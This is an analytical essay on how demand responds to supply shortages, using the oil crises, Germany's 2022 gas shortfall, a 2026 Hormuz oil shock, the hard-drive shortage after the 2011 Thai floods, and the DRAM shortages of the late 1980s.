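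American oil consumption did not pass its 1978 level until 1998, when the economy was about 80 per cent larger. In *World Oil Demand's Shift toward Faster Growing and Less Price-Responsive Products and Regions* (2010), Dargay and Gately found that most of the reduction in oil demand since 1973 came from switching away from fuel oil, the heavier oil used in power stations, factories and home heating. Transport responded much less. Once utilities had switched, that saving could not be repeated, and the remaining demand was less sensitive to price.

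### The price collapse of 1986

High prices also funded new supply. Oil companies developed fields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea, some of which they had discovered before 1973. Between 1979 and 1985, producers outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel, raised their output by about 6 million barrels a day, while world consumption fell by about 5 million.

OPEC tried to support the price by pumping less. Its output fell from about 31 million barrels a day to about 16 million, partly because buyers were running down their stocks. Saudi Arabia made the largest cut, from almost 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to 3.4 million in 1985. Late that year it stopped holding back output and began to win back customers by tying its price to what refiners earned from selling finished fuels. As its output recovered, the average price of crude halved, from $28 in 1985 to $14 in 1986.

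New supply and lost demand thus contributed about equally to the glut, measured from 1979. Lost demand mattered more if it is measured against the growth that oil companies had expected. The investors' mistake resembles the one in the cobweb model, where producers plan for high prices that their own output will bring down. It took much longer to unfold, partly because OPEC held the price up for several years, which encouraged its rivals to keep drilling.

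World oil consumption rose by about 2 million barrels a day in 1986, or some 3 per cent, after the price fell by half. That was too little to rescue producers, and crude averaged less than $25 a barrel in every year until 2000. The new fields kept pumping through most of this period because, like memory factories in a glut, they only had to cover their running costs.

### German gas in 2022

Germany got 55 per cent of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia began to reduce deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, in June and stopped them at the end of August. The price of European gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to more than €300, briefly, in August 2022.

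Many people expected the loss of Russian gas to be a disaster for Germany. In March 2022 Martin Brudermüller, then chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12 per cent. A group of academic economists had forecast a fall of 1 to 3 per cent, and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called such use of mathematical models irresponsible.

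Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) reviewed the forecasts after the winter in *The Power of Substitution*. They had been on the optimistic side of the debate, so they were not neutral, but the figures mostly support them. Germany's economy grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and by 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023. Gas consumption from July 2022 to March 2023 was a fifth below the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021.

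| Users of gas | Usual consumption (terawatt-hours) | Consumption in 2022–23 (terawatt-hours) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

Moll and colleagues had expected power stations to save far more gas, about 45 per cent. But French nuclear reactors were producing less electricity than usual and a drought had reduced hydropower, so Germany needed its gas-fired stations. New supplies from Norway, the United States and elsewhere replaced much of the missing Russian gas, often through terminals in neighbouring countries.

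The disagreement between forecasters was mainly about how easily firms could do without gas. If a factory needs a fixed amount of gas for every tonne of output, and nothing else will do, a 20 per cent cut in gas means a 20 per cent cut in output. Moll and colleagues show how much changes if there is even a little room for substitution. In their illustration, gas makes up 1 per cent of the economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace gas with other inputs when gas becomes relatively expensive, is 0.05. If *g* is the fraction of the usual gas supply that remains, output as a fraction of its usual level is:

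(0.01 × g^(−19) + 0.99)^(−1/19)

If the gas supply falls by 20 per cent, output falls by 2.7 per cent rather than 20 per cent. If the elasticity were 1, output would fall by 0.2 per cent.

With a deeper cut that leaves 70 per cent of the gas, the same formula gives an 11 per cent fall in output. An economy that can replace very little gas loses little output in a moderate shortage, but its losses grow quickly as the shortage worsens.

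Germany turned out to be more flexible than an elasticity of 0.05 implies. Gas rose from around 1 per cent of all spending to around 4 per cent, whereas at that elasticity a 20 per cent cut would have raised it to about 41 per cent. In the same formula, a 4 per cent share corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.14 and an output loss of about half a per cent. This is only a rough check, since buyers all over Europe influenced the price of gas.

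Engineers were often right that their own process had no substitute for gas. The economy had more options, because a firm could buy a gas-intensive product instead of making it. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site in Ludwigshafen. It made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper, and bought some from other countries. A glass maker switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

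Moll and colleagues cite an estimate by Mertens and Müller that 300 products account for about 90 per cent of German industry's gas consumption. Companies trade most of these products internationally, so Germany could import them instead of using scarce gas to make them. A phone maker can't get around a worldwide memory shortage by importing chips from elsewhere.

Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper, fell by almost 20 per cent. These industries make up about 16 per cent of German industrial production, so their losses reduced the total by only about 3 per cent. Output in other industries declined only slightly, despite fears in early 2022 that shortages would spread from energy-intensive industries to their customers, for example from glass to bottles to medicines, until most factories had to stop.

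Some critics thought Germany got through the winter only because it had kept buying Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues calculate that without the purchases from April onwards, storage would still have been about 25 per cent full at the end of the winter, instead of 65 per cent. They assume that consumption would have been the same.

### Prices, weather and lasting damage

Warm weather also reduces gas consumption, so the fall in consumption doesn't directly measure how people responded to the shortage. In *Natural Gas Savings in Germany during the 2022 Energy Crisis* (2023), Oliver Ruhnau and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much gas small consumers, industry and power stations would normally have burned, given the temperature, the season and long-run trends. They counted the difference between this estimate and actual consumption as savings, which came to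 23 per cent in the second half of 2022.

Industry began saving gas in September 2021, when wholesale prices were already climbing. Small consumers did not save much until March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. This timing suggests that industry was responding to prices. Most households had not yet received higher bills in March, so public appeals, fear of a shortage, or a wish not to buy from Russia may have influenced them first. The regression removes the effect of the weather but can't separate these motives from the effect of prices. Consumption tended to be low in months with high prices, but as Moll and colleagues point out, that does not prove that one caused the other.

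When higher prices did reach households, the German government helped them pay without capping the price, so they still had a reason to save gas. It paid each household a fixed sum, equal to 80 per cent of its past consumption times the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a household usually burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rises from 5 cents to 25 cents, so its bill goes from €500 to €2,500. The payment is €1,040, which reduces the bill to €1,460. If the household then uses a fifth less gas, it saves another €500. With a price cap of 12 cents, the bill would be €1,200, but using a fifth less gas would save only €240.

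Economists still dispute whether the crisis did lasting damage. Tom Krebs, who had written one of the most pessimistic forecasts for the trade unions, and Isabella Weber argue in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024) that Germany should be compared with the growth it was on course for before the crisis, which makes the loss look much larger. Moll and colleagues accept that one cannot tell from GDP figures alone what would have happened without the crisis. But they note that a 12 per cent loss would be possible only if the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which nobody believes.

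The strongest evidence of lasting loss comes from energy-intensive industry. In February 2023 BASF announced that it would permanently close one of its two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen, along with several other units. German gas consumption fell again in 2023, although gas cost far less than at its peak, and recovered only a little in 2024. Weak demand for chemicals and competition from China also contributed to the decline. Some of the demand for gas moved abroad. For example, when BASF makes ammonia in America for German customers, it uses American gas.

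### The oil shock of 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed far more oil from the market than the embargo of 1973. World supply fell by 12.8 million barrels a day, or about 12 per cent, between February and April 2026. Governments and companies filled part of the gap by drawing 250 million barrels from stocks in March and April, about 4 million a day.

Lower consumption covered much of the rest. The IEA estimated in August that second-quarter consumption was 4.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Journal, *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*, 2026). The low point was probably May, when consumption was 5.8 million barrels a day below the previous year.

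In February the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast that oil demand would grow that year, with petrochemicals accounting for more than half of the growth. Nearly every later edition lowered the forecast for 2026.

| Month of forecast | Expected change in 2026 (million barrels a day) | Situation in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| February | +0.85 | Before the war |
| April | −0.08 | Second month of the war |
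| May | −0.42 | Strait closed, talks deadlocked |
| June | −1.1 | Interim deal between the US and Iran |
| July | −1.05 | Fighting resumes during the month |
| August | −1.56 | Strait still closed |
| September | −2.5 | Talks deadlocked again |
| October | −2.6 | Exports recovering despite attacks |
| November | −2.7 | Supply exceeds demand for the first time since the war began |

In May the IEA expected second-quarter consumption to be 2.45 million barrels a day lower than a year before. In June it raised the expected fall to 5 million, as reports of actual deliveries came in. Later revisions had more to do with the war. In August the agency still assumed that oil would soon flow again, and expected demand to grow by about 580,000 barrels a day in the last quarter, according to Argus Media's *IEA sees greater oil demand fall in 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast*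 (2026) reported that by September the deadlock had pushed hopes of normal flows into 2027.

In November the IEA expected fourth-quarter oil demand to be down 2.7 million barrels a day, according to Times of Oman's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026). The change to the fourth-quarter forecast accounts for almost three-quarters of the downgrade since August. The agency had misjudged the length of the shortage more than buyers' response to it.

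### High prices or missing supplies

Shortly before April, economists at the bank Societe Generale estimated that the short-run price elasticity of crude oil demand was only −0.024, according to FXStreet's *Oil*. Crude had risen by 47 per cent since the start of the war, and the world had been using 104.8 million barrels a day, so the bank calculated that high prices had cut demand by about 1.2 million barrels a day. If crude reached $150, demand would fall by up to 2.7 million barrels a day.

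With an elasticity that small, crude would have had to become at least six times as expensive for price alone to cut consumption by 12 per cent. Its average price in April was $120, about 70 per cent above the pre-war level. On the bank's figures, a rise of that size cuts consumption by about 1.75 million barrels a day. Even if April's price had lasted all quarter, it would explain only about a third of the fall in consumption.

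The bank's estimate may have been too low. An elasticity of about −0.07 would explain the whole fall at April's price, but only if buyers gave up every missing barrel because it was too expensive. The course of the crisis suggests that some were lost for other reasons. By mid-June crude had fallen to about $82, yet consumption that month was still 4.8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. In early October crude reached $136, while the expected loss for the last quarter was barely half as large. Consumption should not follow the crude price exactly, because buyers take time to respond and the prices of diesel and jet fuel rose more than crude. Even so, prices alone do not explain the timing of the fall well.

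Many buyers couldn't get supplies. The Gulf exports liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and naphtha, a light oil product, which petrochemical plants turn into plastics. In May the IEA found the steepest losses in petrochemicals, because plants were running short of these materials. It expected most of the effect of high prices on fuel use to come later. Societe Generale put the elasticity of naphtha demand at −0.042, so doubling its price would reduce consumption by only about 4 per cent.

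Plants that lacked naphtha could not always get it by outbidding other buyers, because suppliers and governments also chose who would go without, so the price may not have reflected the whole shortage. Across Asia, according to Societe Generale, refiners were cutting production, some companies were declaring force majeure, which excuses them from promised deliveries, and others were putting household fuel first. An elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes is of little use for predicting the effects of this kind of allocation.

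Airlines also cut back early. The price of jet fuel nearly tripled after Gulf exports stopped, and Societe Generale estimated that demand for it was more sensitive to price than demand for diesel. By autumn, diesel was the bigger worry. According to *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year* (Chapman, 2026), the IEA expected in October that diesel would account for a quarter of the year's fall in oil demand, and diesel prices were setting records. As the shortage went on, it spread from buyers who depended on particular Gulf products to lorry and car drivers.

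### What the IEA expects to return

In November the IEA forecast that oil demand would start growing again around March 2027 and rise by 2 million barrels a day over the year, recovering about three-quarters of the 2.7 million lost in 2026. The recovery is smaller when measured against the growth the agency had expected before the war. Compared with growth of 850,000 barrels a day in both years, the shortfall would be about 3.6 million in 2026 and 2.4 million in 2027, a recovery of only about a third.

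LPG, naphtha and ethane, another raw material for plastics, account for almost 80 per cent of the expected increase. Their buyers stopped mainly because they had no supplies, and can start again when deliveries resume. Most of the consumption missed in the meantime is lost rather than postponed, because a plastics plant that stood idle for three months cannot run at double speed afterwards.

Transport fuels should recover much less. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) lists high prices, electric vehicles and more efficient cars among the IEA's reasons. Only the high prices are likely to be temporary. Some of the efficiency gains would have happened without the war, the same difficulty Griffin and Schulman raised about the 1970s.

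The IEA's longer forecasts suggest that any lasting loss of demand will depend heavily on governments. If they respond to the war by speeding up electrification, saving energy and switching fuels, the world will use about 97 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. That is 4.4 million less than under existing and firmly planned policies. But Evans (2026) notes in the climate news site Carbon Brief that the agency's main scenarios barely changed from the year before, despite the largest energy shock in history.

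Producers face a glut well before then. Most of the missing oil comes from existing fields, so supply can return faster than it did in the 1970s, when companies had to develop new ones. The IEA expects world supply to rise by 6.6 million barrels a day in 2027, including 5.3 million from the Gulf, according to Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. Supply would then exceed demand by almost 4 million barrels a day. Governments and companies can use some of that surplus to refill their storage, which would temporarily raise purchases but not consumption.

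## Hard disk drives after the 2011 floods in Thailand

In October 2011, floods in Thailand shut down a large part of the world's production of hard disk drives, then the main storage in almost every PC and data centre. Demand had not surged beforehand, and makers could repair the factories within months. The shortage's effect on demand is therefore easier to trace than in the energy cases, where wars, recessions and new laws all changed consumption at once. But PC sales began to fall for other reasons in 2012, before it was clear how many drive buyers would return.

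### What flooded and when it recovered

Thailand made about 40 per cent of the world's drives, according to Western Digital's *First Quarter Fiscal Year 2012 Conference Call Remarks* (2011). Western Digital (WD), the largest maker at the time, built about 60 per cent of its drives there. It stopped production in the week of 10 October. Water entered its factory at Bang Pa-in the following weekend and its factory at Navanakorn on 18 October. In the flooded buildings, WD had assembled drives and made most of its sliders, the tiny parts that carry a drive's magnetic heads over the disk.

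Seagate, WD's main rival, also had factories in Thailand, but they stayed dry, according to a company statement on TechPowerUp (2011). The flood did damage factories at seven of Seagate's ten largest suppliers, managers reported in the company's *Q2 2012 Earnings Call Transcript* (2012). Seagate had to rework its production plan every 24 hours around whichever parts arrived.

Western Digital pumped out a building at Bang Pa-in by 17 November and was making drives there again on 30 November, according to StorageReview's *Western Digital Offers Update on Thailand Factory Recovery Efforts and Market Effects*. It restarted slider production in January. By late April it could meet customers' demand, according to its chief executive, John Coyne, in Western Digital's *Q3 2012 Earnings Call Transcript* (2012).

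| Quarter | Drives shipped worldwide (million) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2011 | 176 | $51 |
| October–December 2011 | 119 | $66 |
| January–March 2012 | 147 | $66 |
| April–June 2012 | 157 | $65 |
| July–September 2012 | 139 | n/a |
| October–December 2012 | 136 | n/a |
| January–March 2013 | 136 | $62 |
| April–June 2013 | 133 | $59 |

Western Digital (WD) estimated the shipments for 2011 and 2012. It counted 599 million drives in the year to June 2012, and subtracting the other three quarters leaves 147 million for January to March 2012. The first three prices are from the research firm IHS iSuppli, as reported in StorageNewsletter's *HDD Prices Not Expected to Return to Pre-Flood Levels Until 2014* (2012). The later prices are revenue divided by shipments, both from TRENDFOCUS's *CQ2’13 Quarterly Update* (2013), which is also the source of the 2013 shipments. WD's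 own average price was $62 in each of the two quarters without an industry price.

Drive shipments fell by 32 per cent in one quarter. They would have fallen further if makers had not sold about 11 million drives from stock, a figure Coyne gave in StorageNewsletter's *WD* (2012).

### Who went without

WD thought customers would have bought about 170 million drives in the last quarter of 2011 if the factories had kept running. They got 30 per cent fewer, and the average price rose by 29 per cent. If price alone had caused the drop, the elasticity of demand would have been about −1, which is implausibly high for a part that made up 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of a PC. Makers were also choosing whom to supply. Seagate told investors that it could have charged more, but preferred to give up some short-term profit in return for long-term commitments from customers.

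Seagate and WD together made about three-fifths of all drives. The table adds up their shipments from StorageNewsletter's *Seagate*.

| Type of drive | July–September 2011 (million) | October–December 2011 (million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and data centres | 9.3 | 8.1 | −13% |
| Notebook PCs | 32.2 | 25.4 | −21% |
| Desktop PCs | 42.3 | 28.5 | −33% |
| Makers' own brands, mostly external drives | 11.3 | 6.2 | −45% |
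| Video recorders and other consumer electronics | 13.5 | 7.2 | −47% |

Some of these differences arise because WD, whose factories flooded, had been selling most of the branded drives. But WD and Seagate both cut server drives less than branded drives. WD cut its server drives by 27 per cent and its branded drives by 55 per cent, while Seagate cut its by 8 and 29 per cent.

Cloud companies and other server buyers still ran short, because they needed more drives each quarter. In April 2012 Coyne said that demand for high-capacity server drives exceeded supply, although the supply of notebook drives roughly matched demand again. IHS iSuppli judged that the flood had hit server drives especially hard, according to CRN's *Hard Drive Prices To Remain High Until 2014* (2012).

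Large PC makers could secure drives by contract. Nearly all of Seagate's biggest customers signed long-term agreements, which covered more than 60 per cent of its capacity for 2012. Western Digital does not break down its shipments by type of customer, but its revenue shares show that it also favoured manufacturers. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2011, its revenue from PC makers and other manufacturers fell by about 18 per cent, while revenue from distributors and retailers fell by about 35 per cent. The company said it gave priority to customers with little stock between the factory and the final buyer, and expected the rest to use up what they had.

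Small system builders, who buy from distributors, had no contracts and little stock. On Seagate's call in January 2012, a Citigroup analyst put the company's prices to distributors at 50 to 60 per cent above pre-flood levels. Seagate's average price for all drives had risen by only 24 per cent. The company also planned to auction about 200,000 drives to customers who had no long-term agreement or needed more drives than their agreement provided.

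Retail sales of drives fell most, and in early 2012 were running at about half the previous year's rate. Coyne said this was because shops had few drives and did not want to advertise products they might not be able to supply. The rise in drive prices also affected shoppers more than PC buyers, because an external drive is little more than a hard drive in a case. If the hard drive makes up 80 per cent of the product's cost, a 50 per cent rise in its price adds 40 per cent to the total. For a PC in which it makes up 15 per cent, the same rise adds 7.5 per cent.

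### Backblaze and the external drives

Backblaze, a small online-backup company in California, offered unlimited storage for $5 a month and was filling more than 50 terabytes of new drives a day. It bought the drives on the open market. In two weeks, the price of a 3-terabyte internal drive rose from $129 to $349, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*.

The retailers Costco and Best Buy were still selling external drives of the same capacity for $169. From November 2011, Backblaze's staff bought as many as they could, removed the drives from their cases ("shucking", as they called it), and put them in the company's servers. They could not return faulty drives they had opened, and had to pay to recycle the leftover parts, but shucking was still much cheaper than buying internal drives.

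By the middle of the month, shops were limiting customers to two drives each. One employee drove 212 miles around San Francisco Bay, visited ten shops and came back with 46 drives. After Costco banned two of the company's employees from buying more, the company asked friends and relatives across the country to buy drives and post them to California. By mid-February it had collected about 1,800 drives, or 5.5 petabytes, enough for 110 days at 50 terabytes a day.

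Backblaze could have raised its prices, slowed uploads or turned away new customers, but did none of these. Its demand for storage hardly responded to the price of drives. According to iTnews' *Cloud startup saves $600k shucking disks*, the company estimated that its drives would have cost nearly $1.2 million more than planned without workarounds such as removing drives from external enclosures, which saved over $600,000 in two years.

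Shucking, or removing hard drives from external enclosures, got Backblaze the drives it needed but did not add to the world's supply. Each drive it bought this way left one fewer for shoppers at stores such as Costco. Retailers had kept prices low and limited how many drives each customer could buy, so the drives went to whoever was willing to visit the most shops.

### How many purchases came back

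The table compares actual shipments with three assumptions about how many drives customers would have bought without the flood.

| Assumed demand without the flood | Shortfall, October 2011 to June 2012 | Later purchases above assumed demand |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million every quarter | 87 million | None |
| Steady decline from 170 million in late 2011 to 133 million in mid-2013 | 69 million | None |
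| Immediate drop to 136 million, the average for the year after June 2012 | 17 million | 32 million |

On the last assumption, buyers made up the whole shortfall by June 2012 and bought another 15 million drives for inventory. But demand is unlikely to have dropped that far in October 2011, since PC sales held up until the following summer. The assumption of a steady decline is more realistic, and under it there is no sign of a burst of catch-up purchases.

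Some buyers may have returned unnoticed because others were leaving the market at the same time. Coyne saw signs of pent-up demand in the second quarter of 2012, when shipments rose by about 10 million, roughly a seventh of the 69 million shortfall. Shipments usually stay flat or dip in that quarter. However, in Seagate's *Q1 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2012), its chief executive, Steve Luczo, said customers had stocked up that quarter because they were still worried about supply, so not all of those drives went into use. A reasonable guess is that 10 to 15 per cent of the missing drive purchases were deferred, though the true share could be well outside that range.

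PC sales fell only slightly after the flood. According to the research firm Gartner, they were down year-on-year by 1.4 per cent (about 1.3 million PCs) in the last quarter of 2011, and up by 1.9 per cent (about 1.7 million) in the next quarter. If the flood caused the fall and delayed purchases caused the rise, buyers had made up for the lost sales by the end of March 2012.

PC makers got through the winter partly by using up their stocks of drives. They had built up some of these stocks after the March 2011 earthquake in Japan because, according to Western Digital (2011), they would rather have drives on hand than have to look for them.

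Most of the missing drives would have sat in warehouses or gone into external drives and video recorders, rather than into new PCs. Some of the demand for warehouse stock disappeared permanently when makers began shipping directly from the factory to customers, who then needed less stock. Someone who went without a second backup drive for six months also did not need an extra one afterwards.

WD's retail sales fell from about $485 million in the third quarter of 2011 to about $240 million in the first quarter of 2012, then rose to about $520 million by the third. But by then WD's average price was a third higher, and the total included Hitachi's drive business, which WD had bought in March, so the number of drives sold in shops had probably not fully recovered.

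### Tablets, solid-state drives and falling PC sales

Drive makers expected far more demand to return than did. In January 2012, Seagate forecast that customers would want 180 to 200 million drives in the third quarter and that unmet demand would reach the equivalent of 150 million drives by the end of the year. Third-quarter shipments were 139 million. WD had expected 157 million until shortly before the quarter ended, according to DV Hardware's *WD anticipates 11 percent lower HDD demand due to slow PC demand* (2012).

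PC sales had fallen by 8.3 per cent in a year, according to Gartner figures reported by ITWeb. Drive makers had shipped 119 million drives for PCs in the third quarter of 2011. If PC makers' purchases fell in line with their sales, weaker PC sales account for about 10 million of the 37 million drop in drive shipments. Much of the rest came from customers using up excess stock. In Western Digital's *Q1 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2012), managers said that server customers had bought drives before they needed them, partly because of their long-term agreements.

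High drive prices probably did not cause the slump in PC sales, which began only after supply had recovered. Both drive makers blamed a weak world economy, the approaching release of Windows 8 and the spread of tablets. Unlike the Windows release, which could only delay purchases, tablets could prevent them, because an owner who browses the web on a tablet has less reason to replace an old notebook. Luczo expected tablets to lengthen the time between notebook purchases. Tablets also store their data in flash memory rather than on hard drives.

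Solid-state drives, which also use flash, were a closer but expensive substitute for hard drives. The retail price of hard-drive storage rose from 5.5 cents a gigabyte to a peak of 9.5 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices*. Flash cost roughly ten times as much. Solid-state drives suited buyers who wanted a fast, thin notebook and could manage with little storage, and few of these buyers would have gone back to hard drives when prices fell.

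TRENDFOCUS found that shipments of notebook and desktop drives in the second quarter of 2013 were about 15 per cent lower than a year earlier. Shipments of server drives were down only 4 per cent. The total capacity of all drives shipped rose 8 per cent, as customers stored more data on fewer, larger drives.

### Why prices stayed high

Prices did not return to their old level until the autumn of 2013, according to Backblaze (2013), about eighteen months after WD could meet demand again. Even then, drives were more expensive than the earlier trend would have predicted, because the cost of storing a gigabyte normally falls every year.

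Customers rebuilding their stocks could have kept prices up for a while, but restocking can't explain high prices after the middle of 2012. In April 2012 distributors held only about half their usual number of drives, and Coyne had predicted in January that refilling the supply chain would take until the first half of 2013. But by the autumn, many large customers had too many drives. WD's average price nevertheless stayed at $62 in the last quarter of 2012, while PC makers were still running down their stocks, according to Western Digital's *威騰電子 (WDC) 2013 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

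Long-term agreements lasted longer. IHS iSuppli estimated that they fixed prices about 20 per cent above their pre-flood level. But Hitachi's agreements gave some customers lower prices in the second quarter of 2012 than in the first, provided they bought enough. By October, Seagate was negotiating prices a quarter ahead, so many prices could change, and it expected its average price to fall by 5 per cent.

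The mergers fit the timing best. Seagate bought Samsung's hard-drive business in December 2011, and WD completed its purchase of Hitachi's in March 2012. The two largest makers' share of the market rose from 62 to 85 per cent. When an analyst asked Luczo in October why prices would stay flat in early 2013, when they would normally fall, he cited "the structure of the industry" and said makers would not cut prices to win more sales. The makers could all build more drives than customers wanted, and with more competitors, one of them would probably have cut prices to use its spare capacity.

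The companies instead attributed the higher prices to higher costs, since they were paying to repair factories and spread their suppliers over more places. Western Digital's results (2013) allow a rough check. Between the years ending in June 2011 and June 2013, its revenue per drive rose from $46 to $63. The cost of each drive rose by about $8 and gross profit by about $9, so higher costs explain a little under half of the increase. The comparison is imperfect because Hitachi's business brought in more of the expensive server drives.

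Across the industry, revenue per gigabyte fell by 29 per cent in the year to June 2013, so the usual decline in prices had resumed from the higher level that followed the floods.

Manufacturers were also careful not to add capacity for buyers who might never return. WD planned to spend about $650 million in 2012, mostly to restore the capacity it had lost. Seagate had no plans to add capacity, although it forecast a shortage into 2013. Luczo said the company would consider expanding only if the shortage worsened and customers extended their agreements, because it did not want to pay for new capacity and then face a glut. By October 2012, Seagate was cutting its capital spending.

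## Memory shortages of 1987 to 1989 and 2016 to 2019

The DRAM shortages of 1987 to 1989 and 2016 to 2019 had more complex causes than the hard drive shortage of 2011, which eased once workers had repaired the factories. Manufacturers had been slow to add capacity before each DRAM shortage, and each ended as new output arrived and some buyers began using the memory they had stockpiled instead of buying more. The second ended more abruptly because the buyers with large stocks included cloud companies.

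### The 1985 glut and the trade agreement

In January 1984, 64-kilobit DRAM chips were in short supply. Chip makers built more factories, and by the middle of 1985 chips that had cost $5 were selling for 25 cents, according to *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs* (Garfinkel, 1988). By the end of that year, five of the seven American companies that sold DRAM, including Intel, had stopped selling it, leaving only Texas Instruments and Micron.

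The American companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below cost. In July 1986 the two governments settled the dispute with the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department would calculate a minimum price for each Japanese company from its production costs, and Japan would stop its companies from selling in America for less. Japan also agreed to help foreign makers sell more chips in Japan.

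The department based the first minimum prices on old data, and by late September the American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). The next quarter's minimum prices were lower, but chips were still cheap in Asia, and smugglers reportedly drove them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so at a price difference of $2, one trip could save a buyer more than $40,000.

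In February 1987 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, advised companies to cut chip output by 10 per cent so that prices outside America would rise. It had no legal power to compel them, but it could delay their export licences. Companies followed its advice more closely after April, when President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

By then demand was recovering. Garfinkel reports that in July 1988 the computer industry grew for the 19th month in a row. Chipmakers were also converting factories from 256-kilobit chips to one-megabit chips, which hold four times as much. The new chips proved harder to make than expected, and for a time both sizes were scarce.

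### Higher prices, delayed models and less memory

How much prices rose depended on who was buying. *High-Tech Crisis Forces Publishers to Make Tough Choices* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that the spot price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from $2 in early 1987 to as much as $12 in May 1988. Garfinkel found prices of $15 to $18 by that autumn. Irwin gives a much smaller increase, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, probably because many large buyers had contracts. A typical PC used 16 of these chips, which cost its maker $21 more than before on Irwin's figures and $160 more at the spot price of $12.

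Most computer makers had contracts for chips, but their sales had grown so fast that they needed more than the contracts covered. Irwin thinks Japanese chip makers gave priority to long-standing customers. Convex, which made supercomputers with very large memories, had kept close ties with a favoured supplier and never had trouble getting chips. It accepted that it might pay more than necessary when chips were plentiful.

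Sun Microsystems, a maker of powerful desktop computers, raised the price of extra memory from $500 to $750 a megabyte. Buyers of one of its models had to wait 120 to 150 days instead of the usual 45 to 60, and Sun's president expected the shortage to reduce the year's sales by 15 to 20 per cent. Digital Equipment raised its computer prices by an average of 3.5 per cent and its memory upgrade prices by 35 per cent. Hewlett-Packard held back a new PC because it could not get enough chips for both the new model and its existing ones.

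The shortage also spread to video games, which used a related type of memory called SRAM. Japanese makers had neglected SRAM in favour of the more profitable DRAM. Nintendo stopped making 12 older games to free chips for new ones, and postponed a sequel to *The Legend of Zelda* from February to October 1988. Most sales of the sequel were deferred, since people could still buy it eight months later, but sales of the discontinued games were more likely to be lost.

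In the summer of 1988, Apple bought a large stock of one-megabit chips at peak prices, and in September it raised its own prices to recover the cost. Customers kept buying Macintoshes but chose versions with less memory, and some added cheaper memory from other companies, according to Reuters' *Apple Shares Sink on Forecast of Lower Profit*. Apple had to lower its prices again and was left with a stock of expensive chips, according to Markoff (1989) in *John Sculley's Biggest Test*.

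Apple still expected its revenue to grow by 30 per cent that year, so its customers were much more sensitive to the price of memory than to the price of computers. Their total memory purchases fell by less than Apple's memory sales did, because some of them switched to other suppliers.

### How the first shortage ended

People in the industry disagreed about how long the shortage would last. In September 1988 Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, thought it might ease in the first quarter of 1989 or perhaps not until the third, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Chairman Expects Chip Shortage to Continue* (1988). Tsuyoshi Kawanishi, a senior executive at Toshiba, expected the shortage in 1989 to be at least as large as in 1988, Tech Monitor reported. But in February 1989 Markoff wrote that Apple had lost its bet on a continuing shortage.

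Supply was catching up as makers got better at producing one-megabit chips. High prices had also attracted South Korean companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, whose memory business later became SK hynix. When Toshiba and other leading Japanese makers moved to one-megabit chips, Samsung focused on the 256-kilobit chips they were leaving and made a large profit, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

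Weaker demand probably mattered less. Kawanishi said that the computer industry's demand for memory had grown by 25 per cent in 1988, so delayed models and smaller memories had slowed growth but not reversed it. But once buyers such as Apple stopped stockpiling chips and began to use up their stocks, their orders must have fallen more than their use of memory.

### Was the agreement to blame?

Memory prices began to rise in 1987 after falling for twenty years, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Measurement of DRAM Prices*. In *Mismanaged Trade*, Flamm puts much of the blame on the 1986 semiconductor trade agreement between the United States and Japan. He argues that it led Japanese makers to form a cartel, first under the guidance of Japan's trade ministry, MITI, and then on their own, and that they invested less in new factories as a result. The evidence includes wide differences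 in spot prices between North America, Europe and Asia, according to *Flawed Policy*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reported Flamm's estimate that the agreement had added more than $100 to the price of a $600 PC. For a PC with 16 chips, that is at least $6 more per chip. This is plausible for makers that depended on the spot market, but it is far more than Irwin's prices imply.

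The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented American chip makers and had lobbied for the agreement, blamed the shortage on the ordinary cycle. In a statement printed by Tech Monitor, it pointed out that DRAM had also run short in 1975, 1980 and 1984, before the agreement. It said the production lines for one-megabit chips dated from 1985 and 1986, when makers were losing money. Makers were also wary of expanding in 1988 because some customers were placing two or three orders for the same chips.

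The association also argued that the minimum prices could not be keeping chips expensive, since chips were selling for well above them. This does not refute Flamm's argument, because a cartel that limits output can keep prices above any official minimum.

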